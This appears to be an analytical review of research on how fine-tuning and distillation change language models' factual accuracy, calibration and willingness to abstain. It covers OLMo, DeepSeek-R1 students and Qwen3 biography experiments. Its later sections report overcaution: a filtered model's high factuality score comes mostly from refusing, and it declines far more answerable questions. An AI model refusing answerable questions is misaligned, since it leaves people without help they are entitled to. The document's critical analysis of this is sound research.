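Perhaps the models react to any mention of abstaining and ignore the threshold. Moon tested this on 500 of the easier questions, using the same rule with different numbers.

| Model | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| OLMo 2 | 1% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Tülu 3 | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

OLMo 3 abstained most at the lowest threshold, where it should have abstained least. Moon then added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", to the rule at 0.75. OLMo 3's abstention rate rose from 70% to 97%, OLMo 2's from 6% to 94% and Tülu 3's from 4% to 76%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints by less than one point. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, with no threshold or penalty,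 led to an average abstention rate of 55%, compared with 20% for the original rule at 0.75.

A model that already abstains on more than 90% of questions has little room to abstain more. But four other models that Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points. One of the four, Phi-4, declined only 6% of these questions when given no rule, so its refusal training had not made it decline easier questions in large numbers, even though that training had included TriviaQA.

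OLMo 3 was also inconsistent. On 40% of the 1,000 questions, it declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right could lead to both decisions, although the number in the prompt might have changed the estimate.

In another experiment, Moon showed the model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model therefore did not have to judge its own chances. A model following the rule would switch from abstaining to answering at exactly the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, OLMo 3's switching point rose from about 55% to only 68%. Tülu 3 leaned towards answering at every probability tested. It followed the rule much better when the prompt contained no question, which suggests that it could partly apply the rule in the abstract but not to its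 own answer.

### Replies that only look like abstentions

Moon limited replies to 256 tokens, and the grader could count a reply that was cut off as an abstention. On SimpleQA Verified with no threshold, 27% of OLMo 3's replies hit the limit, compared with 2% or less for the other models. Its abstentions there could be mostly unfinished answers, so the real increase in abstention may have been larger than the measured rise from 20% to 88%.

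Truncation explains little of OLMo 3's behavior once the prompt gave a threshold. On the 1,000 easier questions with a threshold of 0.75, 56% of its replies explicitly abstained in the first sentence. Another 14% counted as abstentions without doing so, and only about a quarter of those were truncated. Its score of −0.23 would be −0.14 if all truncated replies counted as abstentions and −0.48 if all counted as wrong.

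In almost all of OLMo 2's and Tülu 3's abstentions on these questions, the grader found no answer, but the model did not plainly decline to give one in its first sentence. The rise in Tülu 3's abstention rate from 4% to 24% on SimpleQA Verified may therefore partly reflect vague or evasive replies.

### Did imitation change the behaviour?

Moon uses three checkpoints of each model, taken after SFT, after preference training and at the end of training. Overconfidence in this table is the average probability a model gave to its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, minus its accuracy, in percentage points.

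| Model | Abstained at 0.75 (three stages) | Overconfidence (three stages) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 48%, 70%, 70% | 18, 26, 27 |
| OLMo 2 | 3%, 3%, 5% | 10, 24, 27 |
| Tülu 3 | 5%, 6%, 5% | 19, 25, 27 |

Preference training made all the models more overconfident but hardly changed their accuracy or discrimination (AUROC). Rescaling all the probabilities by a single factor removed nearly all of the added calibration error. OLMo 3 became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions at the same stage as it began to abstain more on open ones, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

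These comparisons cannot show what SFT on teachers' answers did, because the first checkpoint had already been through it. The nearest thing to a control is OLMo 3 RL-Zero, which the developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. At 0.75 it abstained on 20% of 200 easier questions, while the Instruct model abstained on 70% of the same questions. The imitation hypothesis would predict the opposite if nothing else differed, but the two models' training differed in many ways. The 20% figure for RL-Zero is also doubtful, because a second grading method put it at 1%.

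*Olmo 3* includes one direct test of further imitation. The developers took an SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version and continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B. The model's average score over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and its MMLU score fell from 76.1 to 72.6. When they instead trained the checkpoint to prefer those answers to worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9 and MMLU fell less, to 75.5. They suggest that Qwen3's answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. The experiment did not measure abstention.

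### Training OLMo 3 to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 the rule by fine-tuning it on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. When the prompt included a threshold, the target was OLMo 3's own answer if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold, and "I don't know" if not. One version was trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later one on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the share of the 1,000 easier questions that each version answered.

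| Threshold in the prompt | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, so it had not learned what the threshold meant. The second answered fewer questions each time the threshold rose, including at thresholds it had not seen, and scored above zero at 0.6 and below. It also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason it did better. At 0.75, neither version scored higher than always abstaining would. Both were also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Asking for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions they answered at 0.75 to about 93%.

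On SimpleQA Verified, the first version abstained on all 300 questions at both the 0.75 and 0.9 thresholds. It therefore scored zero, higher than any of the four leading models in the *Nature* paper scored on SimpleQA at the same thresholds.

To check whether the first version had learned what OLMo 3 itself knew, Moon trained a copy on another model's estimates of which questions it could answer. The copy selected questions just as well, so OLMo 3 had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. In a repeat with Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own estimates worked slightly better than another model's, but that result comes from one training run and 500 questions.

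## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models compared with the models they were built from

Moon's earliest OLMo 3 checkpoint had already learned from stronger models' answers, so it could not show what that training changed. Distilled models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a before-and-after comparison, because anyone can download both the students and the models they started from. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. R1 went through both SFT and reinforcement learning. The students had only SFT, on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

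Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared four of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models, and a fifth from the Qwen3 family, with the models they were built from. All five lost accuracy on at least one of two fact tests, and Yao and colleagues conclude that distillation alone makes a model more prone to hallucination. Most of the losses are too large to be due to chance. But the study doesn't report how often the models declined to answer, so they may have lost accuracy by declining more often, by forgetting facts, or both.

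### Accuracy before and after

The models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B graded the replies against the reference answers, using SimpleQA's grading instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Starting model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
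| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

R1, the teacher in the first four rows, scored 28.5 on SimpleQA and 79.0 on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues label Llama-3.3-70B a base model, but Meta released only an instruction-tuned version, which DeepSeek lists as the starting point for its 70B student.

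The distilled models seem to have picked up little of R1's knowledge. R1 answered about four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as Llama-3.1-8B, yet after training on R1's samples, the 8B model got only about half as many right as before. Distilled models may mostly learn how the teacher reasons and pick up few of the facts it mentions, as an experiment in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) suggests. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on chains of thought that ended in wrong answers still raised its accuracy on those same problems by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 points for correct chains.

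The losses also differ between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B lost roughly a quarter to a third of their correct answers on SimpleQA, but their TriviaQA scores changed by less than two points. Perhaps obscure facts are the easiest to lose. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives some support for this. In its experiment, two checkpoints of the same model each answered 1,000 questions ten times. Of the 563 questions that were easy for one checkpoint, 506 were also easy for the other, 56 were of medium difficulty and only one was hard.

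### Which differences exceed chance

If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on *n* questions, the standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as unrelated, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA this comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.072 \times 0.928 + 0.039 \times 0.961}{4326}} \approx 0.0049$$

or about half a percentage point. Chance alone seldom produces a difference of more than two standard errors.

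| Starting model | Change on SimpleQA | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.1 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −2.3 | 0.60 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.3 | 0.49 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.0 | 0.85 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | −2.6 | 0.53 | −4.9 |

Four of the five models therefore really got worse at SimpleQA under these test conditions, and Qwen2.5-14B did not change. The true standard errors are probably smaller than these, because both models in each pair answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question for this reason, but that requires the grade for each answer.

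Yao and colleagues also average the scores on the two tests and report that this average fell for all five students. For Qwen3-14B, it fell by 0.4 points, little more than one standard error, but this small change masks a clear loss on SimpleQA and a clear gain on TriviaQA.

### Replies that go round in circles

Some of the distilled models' responses that were counted as wrong may not have contained an answer. Yao and colleagues describe a fault they call flaw repetition, in which a model keeps restating the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. In one example, a model trained only with reinforcement learning was asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. It repeated an invented quotation until it reached its length limit and never gave an answer.

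A model judge found flaw repetition, or looping, in 9.7% of the wrong answers that R1's 7B student gave on SimpleQA and 17.9% of those it gave on TriviaQA. It found none in the replies of two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The accuracy table does not include the 7B student, but if the 8B Llama student looped as often, loops would account for about 9 of the 52.8 points it missed on TriviaQA. They could explain at most those 9 points of its 16-point fall from the starting model, because the starting model would have got some of the same questions wrong anyway. Accuracy also counts a reply that never reaches an answer the same as a false claim or a decision to decline.

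Less often, in 1% to 2% of the 7B student's wrong answers, the final answer contradicted the chain of thought. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, R1's 32B student settled on Freddie Keppard while admitting that it was not entirely confident. It then answered Fred Hager, with no sign of doubt. (The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band.)

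### Calibration and a table that repeats the accuracies

To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the most common answer. They used the share of the ten replies that matched it as the model's confidence, then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Three of the "before" figures below were calculated from the increases they report.

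| Model | Training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's Qwen2.5-14B student | Distillation | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |

Qwen3-14B had the largest rise in ECE, 0.073, even though its TriviaQA accuracy improved, so an accuracy test would not have detected the problem. The rise of 0.015 for R1's student is harder to trust. Yao and colleagues sampled the Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7 and R1's students at 0.6, and cut off unlikely tokens at different points. Both settings affect how often ten replies agree, and therefore the confidence computed from that agreement. The ECE also doesn't show whether a model became overconfident or underconfident.

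Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal states still contained information about which answers would be right. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state at the end of the question whether its answer would be correct. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% for the Llama-3.1-8B pair and rose for models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

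Nine of the ten numbers in the probe table match the models' TriviaQA scores to the decimal, and the exception is one model's starting score (53.9 instead of 45.4). The numbers also don't make sense as probe results. One model answered 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly and has a probe accuracy of 15.5%, but a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been right 84.5% of the time. The table is probably a mistake, and it adds no evidence that distillation destroyed the models' internal information about whether their answers are correct.

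### Would reinforcement learning have prevented it?

Yao and colleagues compare the distilled models with four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. All four scored higher than their counterparts on both tests.

| Compared with | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
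| GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |

Only the last row compares a reasoning model with a base model. DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained chatbot built from the same base model as R1, and GLM-4-9B had also been post-trained. The Qwen3-32B row compares the same model with and without reasoning before it answers, so it measures the benefit of reasoning, not the effect of any training. On SimpleQA, R1's gain is five standard errors, but the other three gains are between 1.0 and 2.4 standard errors.

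Reinforcement learning without SFT did not help either. The three models trained that way lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA.

On long answers, however, even R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested both on six sets of questions that call for detailed replies, and R1's hallucination rate averaged 10 percentage points higher. The rate for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, was 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factuality. It is therefore far from clear that adding a reinforcement learning stage would have prevented a loss of factuality in DeepSeek's distilled models.

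### Larger losses on other tests

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found much bigger gaps. They used three tests: TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; HalluQA, a Chinese hallucination test; and HaluEval-QA, in which the model chooses the true answer from two candidates. The scores are percentages of truthful or correct replies.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
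|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1's Qwen 7B student | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1's Llama 8B student | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

DeepSeek built the 7B student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and the 8B student from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, not from the model listed above each one in the table. Some of each gap may therefore have existed before distillation.

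The HaluEval-QA scores are also suspiciously low. Choosing at random between two answers would score 50%, but R1's students, including the 14B and 32B versions, scored between 12% and 34%. If the 7B student, which scored 11.6%, chose at random whenever it gave a usable answer, then less than a quarter of its replies were usable. Lack of knowledge can't explain scores this far below chance, but unfinished replies could, as could answers outside the required tags or a consistent preference for the false answer. Li and Ng's results show that these students performed very poorly under the test conditions, but not that they lost this much knowledge.

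### How often R1's students decline

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) counted declined answers on 300 SimpleQA questions. R1's 7B distilled model got 78% of them wrong and declined 20%, and the 14B model got 83% wrong and declined 13%. For the two models that Yao and colleagues also tested on SimpleQA, the accuracy figures are close, though Ren and colleagues' come from only 300 questions. Ren and colleagues found 6.6% for the 32B model and 3.7% for the 14B, against Yao and colleagues' 7.4% and 5.2%. On TruthfulQA, Li and Ng reported 6.9% for the 7B model, while Ren and colleagues scored answers by word overlap and got 53%, so that result depends heavily on how answers are graded.

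Ren and colleagues did not test the starting models. If Qwen2.5-14B declined to answer as rarely as Phi-4's base model did, their counts would suggest that distillation made Qwen2.5-14B more cautious.

The 70B student, by contrast, was built from an instruction-tuned model, which can decline to answer, and it abstained less after distillation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave both models questions with no proper answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing. Across this pair and one other, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but not in their final answers. This is only indirect evidence about factual questions, because noticing that a question lacks information is different from noticing that you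 don't know a fact.

Ren and colleagues provide more direct evidence. As a baseline for their own method, they further fine-tuned R1's 7B student on R1's correct answers to factual questions. Comparing the model before and after this training gives a small test of distillation that covers all three outcomes. The correct column can be calculated from the other two.

| 7B student | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
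|---|---|---|---|
| Before, one reply at temperature 0 | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| After, one reply at temperature 0 | 7.7% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| Before, average of five at temperature 0.6 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 34.3% |
| After, average of five at temperature 0.6 | 8.5% | 82.5% | 9.0% |

At the higher temperature, the share of declined questions fell by 25 points, while correct answers rose by about 5 points and wrong answers by 20. The imitation hypothesis predicts this, since every training example gave an answer. Accuracy more than doubled, so a measure that equates lower accuracy with more hallucination would show the student hallucinating less than before, despite the rise in wrong answers. The test is small, and at temperature 0 the rise in wrong answers is not statistically significant, though the fall in declined questions is.

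Their own method is reinforcement learning that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with rewards for format and factual reasoning. A wrong answer therefore scores 2 points less than declining. After this training, the 7B student's wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, and it declined 41% of the questions. It answered five of the 300 questions correctly, the same number as before. When they deducted a point for declining instead of awarding one, wrong answers rose back to 79%.

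### A cross-table of starting model against student

A small table can show the missing information. In this invented example, a starting model and its student answer the same 1,000 questions. Each row covers the questions on which the starting model had a given outcome and shows the student's outcomes on those questions.

| Starting model | Student correct | Student wrong | Student declined | Total |
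|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 28 | 2 | 70 |
| Wrong | 6 | 318 | 6 | 330 |
| Declined | 4 | 554 | 42 | 600 |
| Total | 50 | 900 | 50 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 7% to 5% after distillation, a loss about the size of those that Yao and colleagues found on SimpleQA. Wrong answers rise from 330 to 900. Of the distilled model's new errors, 554 are on questions that the starting model declined and only 28 are on questions it had answered correctly, so forgetting accounts for few of them.

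If another student forgot 20 facts and declined to answer those questions, it would lose the same two points but still give only 330 wrong answers.

The cross-table also allows a sharper test of the change in accuracy. The starting model alone was correct on 30 questions, and the student alone on 10. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 10 - 20^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.0063$$

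so the fall of 2 points is more than three standard errors. The formula for unrelated scores gives 1.06 points, which would have left the result in doubt.

For reasoning models the table needs a fourth column, so that replies that stop before reaching an answer don't count as declined.

### Making the comparison fair

A cross-table compares two sets of replies, and the first has to come from the exact checkpoint where distillation began. Using a sibling, such as an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, mixes the effects of two different training histories.

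Both models should also get the same instructions, sampling settings and token limit. In Ren and colleagues' results, the same 7B student got 78% of questions wrong at temperature 0 and 62% at 0.6, a larger change than most studies of distillation report. The token limit matters most for reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and made the model give a final answer, which keeps a loop in the reasoning from using up the whole reply.

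Base models need examples in the prompt to produce short answers. Yao and colleagues gave them three, and put the same examples in the user's message for the chat models. This treats both kinds of model alike, but if every example gives an answer, a base model will continue the pattern and never decline. Some examples should therefore show the question being declined. The proportion that do will affect how often the model declines, so it makes sense to try several proportions and compare the two models at each. An evaluator could also start with the Llama-3.3-70B pair, whose starting model can already decline and knows enough SimpleQA answers for a loss to be visible.

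One reply per question is not enough. *evalci* (2026) points out that two randomly sampled runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In a cross-table, this randomness moves questions between cells even if the model has not changed. Running the starting model twice and cross-tabulating the results shows how much movement to expect, and averaging over repeated replies reduces the noise. For a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that pairing the models and averaging reduces the standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

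A measured change between the starting model and the student may have nothing to do with the teacher, because any further training can damage a model's knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data, and its accuracy on facts outside the training set fell 7.4 points from its peak. When they constrained the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, accuracy fell only 1.7 points. The comparison therefore needs a control, which is a copy of the starting model trained for equally long on the same prompts but with its own replies as the targets. The control may get worse too. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that, as post-training goes on, models become more likely to recall false facts they generated themselves. In the invented example, the student gave 570 more wrong answers than its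 starting model. If the control gave 150 more than the starting model, the teacher's replies would account for about 420 of the student's 570.

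## Qwen3-4B trained only on claims its base model can recall

Comparing a student with its starting model can show that training made it less reliable, but not which training answers caused this. To investigate, Becker and colleagues in August 2026 removed every claim that the base model did not already know and trained on the rest. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its factuality score on biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4, mostly because it now refused to write biographies for half of the people.

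### Facts sorted by how reliably a model recalls them

The idea comes from a more controlled experiment. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, short questions about facts in the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or whom someone married. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

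| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions and answers, changing the share of Unknown facts but not the total. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown examples and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised everything. A simple formula fitted its accuracy on test questions well throughout training:

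$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In a run with that mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. On seven kinds of question absent from training, unknown facts still lowered accuracy, but the effect was smaller (3.0 instead of 8.3).

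When a model was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy even on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training only on HighlyKnown facts (40.5%). It seems to have taught the model to use knowledge it could recall only some of the time. A filter that keeps only what a model knows perfectly would remove those MaybeKnown examples.

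Most of these runs gave the model no reason to decline, so they measure lost knowledge and not a change in willingness to guess. But in one run, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, it got 34% right, got 21% wrong and declined 44%. Training on the original answers gave 39% right and 61% wrong, so the change removed about two thirds of the errors and lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

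### Interference between similar facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and saw its accuracy on well-known facts fall about 15 points from a peak of 93% as it learned new ones. They considered three explanations for the drop. The model might have learned to answer regardless of what it can recall, which is the imitation hypothesis. It might have run out of capacity to store facts. Or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones.

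To separate these, they invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes. Training on either kind rewards answering equally and gives the model the same number of facts to store. With a million new facts, the model's score on real places it had known fell by 39 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the codes.

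Mixing pieces of code into the names produced intermediate cases. The similarity below is the cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. Each model learned 10,000 new facts.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces of code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
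| Names with one piece of code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a vector *k* for each subject to a vector *u* for its answer. Training on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject by roughly

$$\Delta s_y \approx \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

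where η is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. The vectors for the invented Bergadena and for Milan point in similar directions, so placing the first in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for the second.

The remedy is to train briefly on known facts, freeze a copy of the model, and then train on the new facts while penalizing any drift in the model's token probabilities from the copy's. Kaplan and colleagues call this self-distillation because the teacher is an earlier version of the student. It cut the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also protected known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

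Kaplan and colleagues find the gap between names and codes hard to reconcile with a general habit of answering. That is a fair conclusion about the errors they counted, which were all on facts the model used to get right, but the imitation hypothesis is mainly about questions the model could never answer. A distilled student could easily suffer both effects, because the unfamiliar facts it learns from a teacher tend to concern real people and places whose names resemble ones it knows.

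### How the filter works

Becker and colleagues moved from single facts to ordinary training data, using 3,468 English prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini split each answer into short claims, about 18 per answer, and marked the 62% that require knowledge. The rest included opinions and conclusions that follow from the prompt.

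For each claim that requires knowledge, gpt-5-mini wrote five questions. The base model answered each question twice, and gpt-5-mini judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated. If $e_j$ of the two answers to question *j* support the claim and $d_j$ contradict it, the claim counts as known when

$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

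A claim passed if at least two of its five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed, and 8,199 failed. gpt-5-mini then rewrote each training answer without the failed claims, or replaced it with a fixed refusal if too little remained. This produced 302 refusals. The whole process, called Recall Rewrite, cost $44.

The filter removes true claims as well as false ones. One volunteer had correctly written that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the rewriter cut the figure. Another volunteer had correctly identified some lyrics as the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed them to U2 every time, and the volunteer's answer became a refusal.

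Other methods estimate what a model knows with less computation. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had the base model write its own training answers to factual prompts, on the assumption that it would mostly write what it knows. UNIT-cut, a method from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), deletes claims from the original answers if the model assigns them a low probability. Becker and colleagues tested both methods, along with a variant of the first that checks the model's own claims against Wikipedia.

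### What the score of 76.4 counts

The models then wrote biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. FActScore, a common measure for long answers, splits a reply into claims and checks each one against a source. In this study, it is the share of claims that the source supports, averaged over all 500 replies. The unsupported counts in the table are calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
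|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Base model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Base model's own, checked | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The study scores a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused all 500 requests would get a perfect 100. Removing the refusals shows how good the remaining biographies were. If the 248 that the filtered model wrote have an average score of *x*, then

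$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248\,x}{500} = 76.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 52$$

The same calculation gives about 34 for the model trained on the original answers. But the two averages cover different people, because the filtered model refused the hard ones. The original model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography on the 248 people both models wrote about, and the filtered model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from 49% to 56%. By a rough estimate from these counts, about nine tenths of the rise in FActScore came from refusing and one tenth from writing more accurately.

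The filtered model mostly declined to write about people whom the original model described inaccurately. For 224 of the 248 people whom only the filtered model declined, fewer than 40% of the original model's claims were true. Asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the original model described a Swedish pop singer, with 21 false claims and one true one. It wrote a mostly correct biography for only one of the refused people, the Brazilian president Lula da Silva.

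Counting claims also lets us compute a score that penalises false ones. With a penalty of one point per false claim, Recall Rewrite scores about +600, UNIT-cut −1,100 and the original training −3,900. Recall Rewrite beats the original training at any penalty above about 0.36, but UNIT-cut beats Recall Rewrite at penalties below 0.6 because it keeps nearly all the true claims. FActScore alone doesn't show this trade-off, and wouldn't even if refusals were rare, because it ignores how much a reply contains. Alibaba's finished version of the model refused 243 people and still produced 6,100 supported claims, so frequent refusals need not mean that the other biographies contain so few claims, though its training used far more data and several more stages.

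### The same refusals with different answers

Recall Rewrite both removes claims the base model can't recall and adds 302 refusals. To separate these two changes, Becker and colleagues varied only the content of the non-refusal answers. Every version of the training set had 302 refusals and 1,777 answers to the same prompts. In one version, the base model could recall all the knowledge claims in the answers, and in the others it could recall half or none.

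| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Share supported | FActScore | Average without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 | 47 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 | 37 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 | 38 |

This is some of the best evidence for the imitation hypothesis. All three models saw equally many examples of declining, but only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge learned to decline questions about obscure people. Making half of the claims unknown almost eliminated refusals, and making all of them unknown did little more harm. The experiment covers only one base model and one data set, and the answers differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain the drop in refusals from 214 to 13.

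The refusals in the training data were needed too. When the researchers kept the filtered answers but only 100 refusals, the model refused to write about 66 people instead of 252, and its FActScore fell to 49.7. The biographies it did write averaged about 42, still better than the original model's 34.

### Needless refusals

The UnknownBench test can reveal needless refusals because it pairs answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones. FalseQA questions contain false premises, NEC questions ask about invented concepts, and RefuNQ replaces a noun in real questions with an invented word. Becker and colleagues report how many unanswerable questions each model declined and what share of its refusals were correct. Because the answerable and unanswerable groups are equal in size, these figures also determine the share of answerable questions each model declined.

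| Test | Unanswerable declined, original | Unanswerable declined, filtered | Answerable declined, original | Answerable declined, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

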